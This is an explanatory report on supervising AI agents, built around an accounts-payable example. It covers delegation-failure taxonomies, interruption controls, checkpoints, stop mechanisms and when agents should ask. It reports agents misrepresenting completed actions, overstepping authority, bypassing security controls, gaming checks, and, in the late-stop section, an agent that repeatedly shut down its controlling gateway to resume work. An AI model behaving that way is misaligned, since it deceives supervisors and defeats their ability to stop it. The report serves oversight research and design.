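Participants readily found the visible errors, and some said that seeing one made them more suspicious afterwards. They fixed 12 of 24 silent errors (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 (9.1%) when a correct task came in between. This suggests that people become more alert after a failure, but that a single success is enough to make them relax again.

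But the samples are very small. The 24 cases came from 12 people and the 11 cases from six. If two more of those 11 cases had gone the other way, the rate would have been 27%. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), although it remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

The 9.1% is also lower than expected. People fixed about 39% of the silent errors that came before the visible failure in a round. If their extra care had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to roughly that level. A correct task after a failure might make people less careful than they were to begin with, but with only six people, the low rate seems at least as likely to be due to chance. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, and it is too weak to decide how often an interface should remind people to check.

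### Which failures do users find hard to notice?

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) examines what goes wrong in ordinary use, which planted errors don't show. The researchers started from 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for delegation failures, in which an agent carries out a task in a way the user didn't expect or want, even if the result is fine. A language model found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts, and the researchers sorted them into 23 categories in seven groups. The examples in the table are invented.

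| Group | Share of reported failures | What it could look like in accounts payable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | The agent queries a ledger that is down for three hours. |
| Not following instructions or the plan | 26.8% | It writes to a supplier that the supervisor removed from the plan. |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | It reports sending a letter that it never sent. |
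| Overstepping or misjudging its authority | 15.7% | It schedules a large payment without asking. |
| Poor social judgement | 6.8% | It agrees with the supervisor's wrong guess about an order number. |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | It quotes one supplier's prices to another. |
| Passing the check but missing the point | 1.9% | It gives every difficult invoice the reason "pending" so that the totals add up. |

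The shares measure what people complain about on Reddit, mostly in coding communities, not how often each failure occurs. People don't post about failures they never noticed, so silent failures are almost certainly underrepresented.

The researchers then showed descriptions of these failures to 73 experienced users of agents. Each person rated five categories for how serious the failure was and how easy it would be to notice. The more serious a category seemed, the harder people expected it to be to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 on a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Four categories stood out as both serious and hard to notice:

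- bypassing a security control
- taking a consequential action without asking
- handing work to other agents without permission, or giving them too much access
- reporting actions that differ from what the agent did

The first three are about how the agent did the work, so a user who looks only at the finished result may miss them. The fourth is a problem with the agent's own report. One Reddit user found that an agent had reported updating 15 files but had left one of them unchanged.

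These are opinions about how noticeable the failures are and don't measure whether people would catch them. Each category had only 14 to 17 raters. People who had experienced a type of failure thought it was easier to notice than people who only found it plausible did. This is expected, since they could only report failures they had noticed.

Companies that ask staff what has gone wrong will probably hear about only some of the failures. Before seeing any descriptions, only 36 of the 73 users could recall a specific delegation failure, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. Of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery and apology, 13 had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

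### Which remedies have been tested?

The best-tested remedy is to show users the agent's assumptions and the requirements it has not met. In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, this didn't help people catch more errors in finished work, but it may work better earlier, while the user can still make the decision. Felder and colleagues found that developers who saw the assumptions in a plan asked for more tests and evidence.

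*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) tested a tool that turns such assumptions into yes-or-no questions before and during the work. Fourteen programmers each did one task with Aporia and one with Claude Code. Afterwards, without looking at the code, they described the rules it followed, such as who could read a submitted paper. With Claude Code, 12.1% of the rules they described conflicted with the code, compared with 4.7% with Aporia. One programmer wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, although the code let anyone open the PDF. Aporia didn't measurably increase the mental effort of the work. It also wrote tests based on people's answers, so the questions alone may not explain the difference in accuracy. The study didn't test whether people could find errors in their code.

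In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people readily found the errors that made a test fail, which gives some support for making failures visible. But they couldn't move on until the tests passed, so the result doesn't show that people would act on a warning they were free to ignore. The researchers also propose, but didn't test, showing what a passed test does and doesn't establish, highlighting requirements without a test, and helping users design their own checks. The payables department could add a simple warning for when several suppliers come up short on the same day. If this check had run before the agent wrote to anyone, it could have revealed the warehouse's late bookings.

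Ways to check an agent's work without relying on its own report are still mostly proposals. Mittal and colleagues suggest screenshots or short video replays recorded by the system, and a trace organised by the user's goals instead of by time. Screenshots alone are unlikely to be enough. People missed 11 of 24 wrong answers even though screenshots were available in both versions of the interface, and the participant with the pizza order could have looked at the cart in the browser.

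It would be safer to have software compare the agent's report with other records and alert the supervisor only when they disagree. For example, it could check the agent's list of scheduled payments against the bank's, and its list of letters against the mail server's. That would catch a letter the agent reported but never sent. It would not catch the four mistaken complaints, because those letters were sent and matched the delivery records. To catch those, somebody would have had to ask the warehouse whether the goods had arrived.

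## What happens when a user interrupts or redirects a running agent?

At 11:30 the payables supervisor pressed pause, told the agent to disregard yesterday's delivery records, and restarted it from a checkpoint. Each control affects the work in progress differently.

### Five ways to step in

| Control | What the harness does | When it helps | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate stop | Cancels the model's output and the running action, and starts nothing new | The agent is doing damage | The bank has a payment that the ledger doesn't show |
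| Pause at a safe point | Lets the current action finish, then waits | The user wants to check something first | The current action is the harmful one |
| Queued message | Shows the model the message before it chooses its next action | The agent needs a correction or one more fact | The model misreads or ignores it |
| Direct takeover | Gives the person control of the agent's browser or screen | A step is quicker to do than to explain | The agent doesn't know what the person changed |
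| Return to a checkpoint | Restores an earlier state of the work | The run went wrong at a known point | Letters and payments already sent stay sent |

Claude Code users can stop the agent immediately or queue a message for it. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the agent reads a queued message as soon as the running tool calls finish, often within the same turn. An interruption discards the rest of the turn, and the agent then has to repeat reasoning it had already done. In one exercise, the handbook tells users to interrupt only when the agent crosses a boundary, for example by writing outside its folder or making a network call.

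A queued message is a poor way to stop an agent in an emergency, because the user seldom knows how long the running action will take. It works better when the agent's work so far is still correct, as when the supervisor wants the waiting invoices grouped by supplier.

After a direct takeover, the agent may keep using what it saw before. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) shows this with an agent that maintains a shop's software. The agent read a file that set the free shipping threshold at 100. The researchers lowered the threshold to 50 outside the agent's view, then asked whether an order of 60 qualified, and the agent answered no. If a supervisor corrects an order number by hand, the harness should therefore make the agent reread the page before it continues.

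### What a checkpoint has to contain

In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) saved and restored running coding agents thousands of times for an experiment. Each save included everything the agent had seen, its files, the state of the harness, the available tools, the system settings, and counters such as the number of steps taken. This let them continue the same run in two different ways from one save.

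A payables agent would also need the current version of the intent declaration, any permissions the supervisor has granted, with their expiry times, and a list of its effects outside its own files, such as payments made and letters sent. Restoring a checkpoint must not roll back this list, or the agent would lose its record of payments already sent to the bank.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping one current specification and a separate record of completed changes, current failures and completed checks. If an earlier claim by the agent conflicts with the files, the files take precedence, and the conflict stays visible. In accounts payable, the bank's records would take precedence over the agent's claims in the same way.

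The book also gives a reason to rewrite the specification after a change instead of just adding a message. It cites a 2025 simulation of more than 200,000 conversations, in which 15 models did 39% worse on average when they received their instructions over several turns than when they received them all at once. The loss may be quite different for agents, because the models in the simulation were not operating tools, and an agent gets feedback that can correct some wrong assumptions. But changing the date in the declaration itself takes the supervisor little effort.

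### Actions and sub-agents already under way

After a user presses stop, text can keep arriving and the old request can delay the new one. In *Serving a Revisable World*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested this at NVIDIA with vLLM, a program many companies use to run language models. After they aborted requests in 18 trials, the receiving application still got a total of 170 tokens (short pieces of text) that had been waiting in queues. In another test, the replacement request waited 3.2 seconds for the old one to reach a point where the server could stop it.

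RETIRE, a system built by Zhang and colleagues, gives each attempt at a task a version number. When the user changes the instructions, the server raises the number and rejects any output that carries the old one, even if the old computation is still running. The server then saves the work that both versions can use, such as the text the model has already read. Zhang and colleagues call this rule "revoke first, preserve second".

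A deliberately hard test of RETIRE used the busiest two minutes from a month of recorded coding sessions, with 24 interruptions in three bursts. With ordinary aborts, up to 22 obsolete runs were still going at once, and only three of nine final versions made progress. With RETIRE, all nine made progress and no obsolete output got through. After a single interruption in a controlled test, RETIRE produced the first new output about 17% sooner than an ordinary abort and restart, a difference few users would notice.

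RETIRE controls only the model's output and memory, and leaves outside actions to the harness. But the rule would also suit payments. Each payment order could carry the version number of the instructions behind it, and the bank connection could reject any order with an outdated number.

An interruption or correction must also reach any sub-agents to which the main agent has handed parts of the job. If the supervisor stops only the main agent, a sub-agent running as a separate process may keep paying invoices. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes an agent trained to pass changes on. When the user sends a correction during a run, the agent updates a shared task board, invalidates the tasks that depended on the old instruction and notifies the active sub-agents. If the user only asks a question, the agent answers briefly while the other work continues.

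A question can keep an agent from returning to what it was doing. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) tested five voice agents that the user interrupted while they were reporting a result. The agents went back to the unfinished report 74% of the time after a pause but only 49% of the time after a side question, even though their instructions told them to resume in both cases. They also lost track of how much the user had heard, since audio that an agent has sent may not have played yet. A supervisor who asks "how many are left?" should check that the work has started again.

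A sub-agent may also receive a message without acting on it. *When the Plan Changes* (2026), a test environment for teams of agents, delays notices and separately tracks whether each agent received a change, adopted it and did the work it required. An interface could make the same distinction by showing a sub-agent as "notified" until it has ceased to act, and only then as "stopped".

### Effects that can and can't be taken back

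How much an interruption can save depends on what the agent has already done. A reversible effect, such as an invoice being marked as matched, leaves no trace once someone undoes it. A compensable effect stands, but a second action can offset it, as when a supplier refunds a payment. An irreversible effect can be neither undone nor offset. For example, once a supplier has read a mistaken complaint, the supervisor can only apologise.

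An effect can change category over time. A payment that the bank will release at four o'clock is reversible at three and at best compensable at five. If the interface shows "can be cancelled until 16:00" next to each payment, the supervisor knows how long she has to decide.

Compensation is itself an action. Asking a supplier for a refund, for example, means writing to someone outside the company, who may refuse. An agent that has just received a stop command should therefore list the possible compensations and wait, unless its authority limits already allow them.

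### The cut-off date changes after 25 payments

Suppose that on 30 November the agent is paying 40 approved invoices, all due on or before that day. Each is below €10,000, so the agent doesn't need to ask before paying. After 25 payments have gone out, the treasury department decides to keep more cash in the account over the month-end. The supervisor tells the agent that the cut-off date is now 20 November.

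| | Due by 20 November | Due 21–30 November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Already paid | 17 | 8 |
| Not yet paid | 7 | 8 |

In a bad response, the agent says it will use the new date but keeps working from a list it made that morning, and the date filter in the ledger is still set to 30 November. It pays all 15 remaining invoices and reports that it has paid every invoice due by 20 November. The report is true, so the supervisor has no reason to suspect that eight of the payments went against her instruction.

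Restarting from the morning's checkpoint with the new date could be worse. If the restored record shows no payments, the agent will pay all 24 invoices due by 20 November, 17 of them for the second time. A unique reference number for each invoice would prevent the duplicate payments, provided the bank or the ledger rejects repeated numbers.

In a good response, the harness holds all new payments as soon as the message arrives. The agent then asks the bank what has gone out instead of relying on its own record, and finds 26 payments. One of these, for an invoice due on 27 November, was already on its way when the supervisor pressed Enter, so nine payments now fall after the cut-off. The bank has not yet released five of them, and the other four have left the account.

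The agent changes the filter, makes a new list of the seven invoices it still has to pay, and asks the supervisor whether to cancel the five. It can pay the seven while it waits, because they are due whatever she answers. It lists the four payments that have already gone out but doesn't try to recover them. The company owes that money anyway, and she may decide that asking for it back would annoy the suppliers for little gain.

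The €10,000 limit and the ban on changing bank details still apply because she changed only the date. *When the Plan Changes* similarly sorts work into what served the old goal, what serves the new one, and obligations that remain after the change.

### How well do agents take up a change?

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, built InterruptBench to measure how agents respond when users interrupt or redirect them. They used a language model to split the user's request in each of 165 tasks, on five websites including a shop, a map and a forum, into an opening request and a later message. The later message could be an addition that supplies a missing detail, a revision that corrects a wrong one, or a retraction that drops an unnecessary condition. They checked that the agent needed this message to get the right answer.

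An agent first worked through the opening request alone. The researchers then replayed that run, inserted the message 60% of the way through, and let the agent continue from there. They measured success as

SR(k) = (number of tasks with τ ≤ k) / N,

where N is the number of tasks, and τ is the number of actions the agent needed after the message to achieve the final goal. SR(10) is therefore the share of tasks the agent completed within ten further actions.

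With additions, Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 50% within ten actions and 55% within 30. Within 30 actions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 44% and Claude Haiku 4.5 38%. The three open-weight models, from DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral, ended between 23% and 30%. The curves rose quickly at first and then flattened. If an agent still hasn't adapted after about ten actions, the user will probably do better to stop it and restate the task than to wait.

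The researchers also recorded how often the agent reached the final goal without getting the message. The Opus figures below are calculated from their case counts.

| Type of change | Success with the message | Success without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 55% | 13% |
| Revision | 54% | 2% |
| Retraction | 52% | 30% |

Agents often succeeded even when they missed a retraction, because a search with an extra condition can still find the right product, but they almost never succeeded when they missed a correction.

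These figures don't show how much the interruption itself reduced success, because no agent received the complete request at the start for comparison. Opus failed 45% of additions, but it may have failed some of those tasks even without an interruption. In the same study, success rose from 21% with one message to 42% with three, but each message supplied information the agent needed, so the increase isn't evidence that frequent interruptions help.

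The timing of the message had a modest effect. Opus did worst when the message came early, with a success rate of 47% when it arrived 20% of the way through the run and 57% when it arrived at 80%. Sonnet's success rate fell slightly between the same two points, from 47% to 42%.

One failed run closely resembles the bad response in the payments example. The user wanted to compare the walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University. The agent had already entered a starting point on the map when the user told it to start from Randyland, a local landmark. An agent can acknowledge this message but leave the old address in the "From" field, and then report travel times from the wrong place. In the successful run, the agent changed the field and recalculated both routes on the map before answering. A user can check for this mistake by looking at the form or filter instead of the agent's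 reply.

### Results on newer models

Opus 4.5 is no longer among the best models. In SWE-Shift, Huang and colleagues tested 17 newer coding systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 120 scenarios. They saved each run partway through and continued it twice, once undisturbed and once with a change, which could come at any of nine points.

| System | Success without a change | Success with a change | Share of undisturbed successes that survived the change |
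| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 25% | 30% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62% | 18% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 54% | 16% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 13% | 24% |

This design fixes the main weakness of InterruptBench, since the undisturbed run shows whether the agent could have done the task. The losses are large, but the scoring was strict. A run failed if it missed any of several checks, such as keeping a colleague's work intact or looking at the current state before editing. Only some of the 12 types of change resemble a message from a user. Others are technical, such as a change to a tool or its login, and in that type of scenario no system succeeded both with and without the change.

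For the changes closest to an interruption, a system's score reflects how often it succeeded both with and without the change, with credit also given if it finished before the change arrived. When a hidden requirement was revealed during the run, Fable scored 16% and Astra 15%, while 13 of the 17 systems scored zero. Agents did much better when a user had added code by hand where the agent was working. Fable scored 61% on these changes, and the open-weight model Kimi-K3 scored 64%. Coding agents may therefore handle direct takeover more easily than a new requirement, perhaps because they can read the user's work in the file.

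SWE-Shift also tested effects outside the agent's files, where the agent had to find out what had happened, keep the valid effects and compensate only where it had authority. Astra scored 22%, and 13 systems scored zero. In one case, a cancellation arrived after the effect had occurred. The agent compensated for the effect but failed the run because it had not preserved the rest of the work. Similarly, a payables agent could recover a payment but corrupt the ledger.

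Late changes hurt the strongest systems most. Astra scored 20 percentage points lower when the change came at one of the last three points in the run than when it came at one of the first three, and Fable scored 15 percentage points lower. Opus 4.5 showed no such decline in InterruptBench, so the effect probably depends on the kind of work.

For five of the systems, not including Astra, the researchers announced the change, gave the agent a fresh view of the current state and removed the conversation from before the change. Together these steps raised scores by 6 to 9 points, but only to between 11% and 18%. In four systems, removing the old conversation produced the biggest gain. A company could copy these steps by restarting the agent from the current records and an updated declaration after any major change, but it shouldn't count on them to make the agent reliable.

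After an interruption, an agent may also fail to go back to an earlier requirement. *Switch-SWE* (2026) switches coding agents between unfinished tasks. In one case, an agent working without a switch passed all seven tests for the new behavior. In the other run, the agent had wrongly judged the first part of the task finished before it was switched to other work. When it came back, it built the second part on the unfinished first part and passed only three of the seven tests. All 732 older tests still passed in both runs, so a user who checked only those would have missed the problem.

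How well a customer service agent handles a change of goal can depend heavily on the model. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man et al., 2025) tested agents with simulated customers who changed their goal mid-conversation. GPT-4o recovered from 92% of the changes in airline booking, while a Gemini model recovered from only 49%. In retail tasks, more than 80% of tool calls were redundant, which suggests that agents often repeated work they could have kept. These models are old, so their scores matter less than the finding that ordinary success rates hid the difference in recovery.

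### Interrupting a model while it reasons

Language models often write out a long chain of reasoning before they act, and an interruption may arrive in the middle of it. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) interrupted open-weight models in three ways, at different points while the models solved mathematics and programming problems.

When researchers forced a model to answer at once, it usually did better the longer it had already been reasoning. But when they cut it off early on a hard problem, it often kept reasoning inside the answer, which could become ten times longer than normal. They call this reasoning leakage. In code, the extra reasoning sometimes appeared as comments.

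When asked to hurry, a model sometimes stopped reasoning almost immediately and answered wrongly, a failure called panic. Accuracy on hard problems fell by as much as 30%. Using a larger model did not help, since the 120-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS panicked in 53% of cases and the 20-billion-parameter version in 31%. Telling a running agent to hurry may therefore be riskier than users expect.

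Changing the problem itself reduced accuracy by up to 60%, with the largest losses after late changes. Some models treated the correction as unreliable, returned to the original wording and kept using the old numbers. Adding a line in the model's own voice confirming that the update came from the user solved this on the easier mathematics problems and helped somewhat on the harder ones. Continuing still usually took less computation than starting again.

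An agent has good reason to distrust some corrections, such as the email with the new bank account. So the harness should add a line like this only to messages the supervisor typed herself, never to text the agent found in a mailbox.

These experiments used no tools, and most of the models were fairly small because the big commercial services don't let outsiders edit a model's reasoning. Wu and colleagues saw the same three problems when they imitated the setup with GPT-5.4-Mini, but this result doesn't show how the model behaves when it reasons normally.

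### How often people interrupt, and why

In all these experiments, the researchers decided when to interrupt. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often users interrupt in practice. It is the original source of the earlier finding that experienced users let the agent run without approval more often than new users but also interrupt it more, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. A turn runs from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. Users moved to automatic approval gradually, over hundreds of sessions.

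Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. The lists include only common reasons, so the percentages don't add up to 100%.

| Why people interrupted Claude | Share | Why Claude stopped itself | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
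| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

About a third of interruptions supplied information the agent should have had or corrected its mistakes, while only 5% changed the requirements. InterruptBench's additions and revisions are therefore closer to everyday use than a change of mind like the new cut-off date. Another 17% of interruptions came from people who thought the agent was stuck or doing too much. These users mainly need a way to stop the agent quickly and a record of what it was doing.

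Users and Claude Code both stop the work more often as tasks get harder, but Claude Code's stops increase faster. It asks clarifying questions more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest, and it asks more often than people interrupt. Anthropic cautions that some of these questions may be unnecessary or badly timed, and that features such as plan mode may affect the numbers.

The study found a related pattern among companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models. People had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. However, nearly half of the tool calls came from software engineering, where people can undo most changes. An agent that pays invoices and writes to suppliers would take irreversible actions much more often.

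The median agent turn lasts about 45 seconds, so most turns are too short to interrupt. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. A good stop control matters most in the longest turns, because the agent can do a lot before anyone looks.

Anthropic's staff seem to show the opposite trend. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while success on their hardest tasks doubled. Both results can be true, because this one follows a group over time as the product improved, while the other compares interruptions per turn between users with different amounts of experience.

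The study is limited to one company's models, and its detailed results come from a coding tool whose output users can test. Accountants may find it harder to see when to step in. Claude classified the reasons, and privacy rules kept people from checking the transcripts by hand. The data also predate August 2026, when auto mode replaced most approval prompts. With fewer prompts, new users may interrupt more than the 5% in the study, or they may watch less.

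Anthropic concludes that the rise in interruptions indicates "some form of active monitoring" and that rules should not require approval of every action. The first conclusion is plausible, but the study didn't measure whether people interrupted in time, so it can't show that their monitoring was as safe as approving each action.

### When a stop comes too late

A written request to stop works only if the model receives it, understands it and complies, and each step can take too long or fail. ClawBeat's *'I broke something'* (2026) summarises a TechRadar story about a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that rate, a user who needed ten seconds to notice and press stop would have lost nearly 5,000 files. If the agent deleted them all with one command, a queued message would have reached the model after all the files were gone.

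Even shutting down the software may not stop an agent. *When your agent becomes the thing you need to debug* (claudenews, 2026) describes an owner who was trying to repair a broken setup. Every time the gateway that controlled the agent came back up, the agent resumed its interrupted work and shut the gateway down again to keep going. The account is second-hand, has few details, and doesn't show how common such failures are. They happen because software that resumes saved work after a crash will also resume it after a deliberate shutdown, unless it has instructions not to.

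A stop control therefore has to work outside the conversation, without the model's cooperation. For the payables agent, pressing it should make the harness refuse every new action, including those of sub-agents. It should also suspend the agent's access to the bank, the ledger and the mail server, in case a process keeps running outside the harness. A setting that the agent cannot change should prevent any restart until a person allows it. The supervisor should be able to use the control from her phone without asking IT. The EU's AI Act requires a stop function for high-risk systems, but ordinary companies also need one for practical reasons.

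An abrupt stop can also do damage. If it comes after the agent sends a payment but before the payment is recorded in the ledger, somebody may pay the invoice again. The control should therefore block new actions immediately, let the software finish recording those already under way, and then show the supervisor which actions were under way. The company should test this during a run with several sub-agents and check the bank's records, rather than the agent's screen, to see whether payments have really stopped.

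## When should an agent stop and ask?

People can interrupt an agent only while they are watching it. An agent can also stop on its own and ask, as the payables agent did at 1:15 when an order number matched orders from two different years. That question took ten seconds to answer, but twenty an hour would repeatedly interrupt the supervisor's other work, so the agent needs a rule for which questions are worth asking.

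### Comparing the costs of acting and asking

In 1999, Horvitz framed the decision as a choice between acting, asking and doing nothing. The example was LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook. It estimates from each email the user opens how likely the user is to want to schedule a meeting, and then takes the option with the highest expected utility. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, the expected utility of acting is

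p × (value of a wanted action) + (1 − p) × (value of an unwanted action).

LookOut makes the same calculation for asking and for doing nothing. An unwanted question usually bothers the user less than an unwanted action, but if the user does want the action, acting without asking is better. This gives two thresholds for p. LookOut does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the higher one.

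Doing nothing makes sense for help that nobody requested. Once a user has delegated a task, the choice is mostly between acting and asking. Suppose an employee tells an agent to book a hotel room near the Portland office, and the company has offices in Portland, Oregon, and Portland, Maine. Let p be the chance that the agent's reading is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of asking. If an answer always settles the matter, acting costs (1 − p) × L on average and asking costs c. The agent should ask when

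(1 − p) × L > c, which is the same as p < 1 − c/L.

Suppose the agent is 90% sure she means Oregon. The room costs $400 and is nonrefundable, and a question takes $15 of her time. Booking without asking would lose an average of 0.1 × $400 = $40, which is more than $15, so the agent should ask. It should book without asking only if it is more than 1 − 15/400 = 96.25% sure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that no other threshold has a lower expected cost, provided the agent's confidence matches how often it is right.

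The result depends heavily on the circumstances.

| Situation | Average cost of acting | Cost of asking | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The original case | $40 | $15 | Ask |
| The hotel allows free cancellation, and rebooking takes $10 of effort | $1 | $15 | Book |
| The agent is 99% sure, but a mistake would also make her miss a meeting worth $5,000 | $54 | $15 | Ask |
| She is on a plane for six hours, and the price rises by $5 an hour | $40 | $45 | Book |

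In the third row, she can't get the meeting back, so even a 1% chance of error justifies a question. In the last row, the slow reply makes asking slightly more expensive than guessing. But the agent could also book a refundable room for $20 more, which comes to $21 on average with the possible rebooking included. Horvitz recommends this kind of smaller, safer step. When LookOut can't identify the day of a meeting, it shows the user the relevant week instead of guessing.

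A slow reply matters less if the agent has other work to do. The payables agent has 140 invoices, so leaving one until after lunch does almost no harm. If a wrong guess could send €14,200 to a fraudster, avoiding a few hours' delay is rarely a good reason to guess.

### Answers that settle only part of the matter

Real answers can leave some doubt. The employee might reply "the same one as in March", and the agent's travel records for March might be incomplete. If the agent expects to be right with probability q after the reply, the question is worth asking when

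(q − p) × L > c.

With the original numbers, a reply that raises the agent's chance of being right from 90% to 95% saves $20 on average, which is more than the $15 cost of asking. If the reply raises it only to 93%, the saving is $12, which is less than the cost. If no possible reply would change what the agent does, asking has no value, however unsure the agent is.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built this calculation into an agent. A language model lists what the user might mean and gives each possibility a probability. It then simulates replies to several questions, estimates how much each question would improve the decision, and subtracts a penalty for asking. The agent asks the question with the highest resulting value and repeats the calculation until no question would improve the decision by more than the penalty.

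The researchers tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking a question. Its main advantage is that it takes the stakes into account, so nobody has to pick a new confidence threshold for each task. But the researchers set the penalties themselves, and the method relies on the model's own probabilities.

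### How reliable is an agent's confidence?

An agent is well calibrated if it is right in about 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence. If the hotel agent reports 97% confidence but is right only 90% of the time, it will book without asking and lose $40 on average to avoid a $15 question. An agent that reports 90% but is right 98% of the time makes a cheaper mistake, because it asks a $15 question to avoid an average loss of $8.

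Overconfidence seems to be the more common problem. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted 77% success but succeeded at only 22% of their tasks. The agents' confidence was most realistic when the researchers told them to look for bugs. Predictions made before the work began tended to distinguish successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work, although the difference was not always significant.

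DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how sure a model has to be before it acts. They asked eight models to predict outcomes such as whether a loan would be approved or a hotel booking cancelled, and gave them a hint that included the accuracy of a simple prediction rule. Each model then chose whether to act on its prediction or hand the decision to a person. They estimated the accuracy at which each model would hand over half of its decisions.

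This threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano, so with the hotel room, GPT-5-mini would probably have guessed and GPT-5-nano would probably have asked. For Llama 3.3 70B it was above 100%, so the model would tend to hand over most decisions even if it were certain of being right. Neither the size of a model nor its family predicted its threshold. The models are small or old by now, but the spread suggests that a company should test its own agent before relying on it to judge when to ask.

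### What is the agent unsure about?

A single confidence figure also hides the cause of the doubt, and a question can settle only some causes.

| Cause of doubt | Example | What a question can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unclear goal | "Urgent invoices first" could mean the earliest due date or the angriest supplier. | Settle it, because the supervisor knows what she meant |
| Conflicting evidence | The delivery note lists 80 boxes and the warehouse record lists 60. | Help, if it goes to someone who can find out |
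| Missing access | The ledger rejects the agent's password. | Tell someone about the problem, but not fix it |
| Lack of authority | The agent wants to schedule a €14,200 payment. | Obtain permission, but no new facts |
| No progress | The agent has run the same search three times. | Little, unless the agent can say what it lacks |

The cost rule doesn't apply when an action exceeds the agent's authority. Even if the agent is sure that the €14,200 payment is correct, it still has to ask, because the limit exists so that a person makes the decision.

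When evidence conflicts, the agent should first check whatever it can look up itself, and then choose whom to ask. The person who assigned the task may not know the answer. In a test task from *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), a user wants an agent to order some things for their brother, but the brother has sent more money than the listed items cost. The user has to ask the brother, who forgot to mention a paper shredder.

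Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tried to separate uncertainty about the request from other uncertainty. An agent told to "find me a shirt" may be unsure because many shirts look alike or because the user gave no size. At each step, Matsnev's agent scores its confidence in the next action and how incomplete the request seems, and it uses only the second score to decide whether to ask a question.

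Matsnev tested this with five models on shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked details. The agents were scored by F1, which falls with both missed and needless questions. On the household tasks, using the two numbers raised average F1 by 73% compared with a single confidence figure, and by 36% compared with a single figure when the agent could also see its figures for earlier steps. On the shopping tasks, the two numbers did better than both alternatives with every model. However, any question about an incomplete request counted as correct, so the test shows that the agents noticed something was missing but not that they asked about the right thing.

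An agent may not notice that it is making no progress, so the harness should watch for signs. Xu (2025), in *Agentic Metacognition*, proposes a monitor that calls in a person when the agent makes the same tool call with the same details three times or takes unusually long. These triggers are sensible, but the experiment barely tests them, because the monitor called in a person in only three of 517 runs. Those three handoffs can't explain why the agent succeeded in 84% of runs with the monitor and 76% without it.

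The harness should also record why the agent stopped. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard from the company Brightbeam AI, requires that "I should not decide this" look different from silence, a timeout or a failure. If all of these appear as "waiting", the supervisor can't tell which invoices need her decision and which need a repair by IT.

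### Do agents ask when they should?

Claude Code stops to ask more often than people interrupt it, but that comparison doesn't measure whether it asks the right questions. To test this, researchers remove facts from a task and record which missing facts the agent asks about.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) did this with 300 tasks, half of them database queries and half software changes. Each task had three to five gaps, such as a query for "quick pit stops" in motor racing that didn't specify how quick. Agents could ask a simulated person for help, but the person answered only questions about the gaps. The table shows three of the four models.

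| Model and type of task | Success with all the facts | Success when it had to ask | Gaps it never asked about | Questions that addressed no gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 38.8% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 40.8% | 64.4% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 77.3% | 45.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 65.4% | 73.7% |
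| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 63.8% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 73.0% | 47.7% |

Success means at least one of three attempts passed. The agents missed many gaps and also asked many needless questions, so making them ask more often wouldn't be enough. When GPT models failed, they usually acted on a wrong belief without noticing that anything was missing. Claude noticed more often, but in 45% of one class of its failures, it stated in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

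The success rates make the problem look worse than it is in everyday work, because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents almost never solved without asking, and required an agent to resolve every gap in a task to pass. Some of the questions that addressed no gap might also have been reasonable to ask a real colleague.

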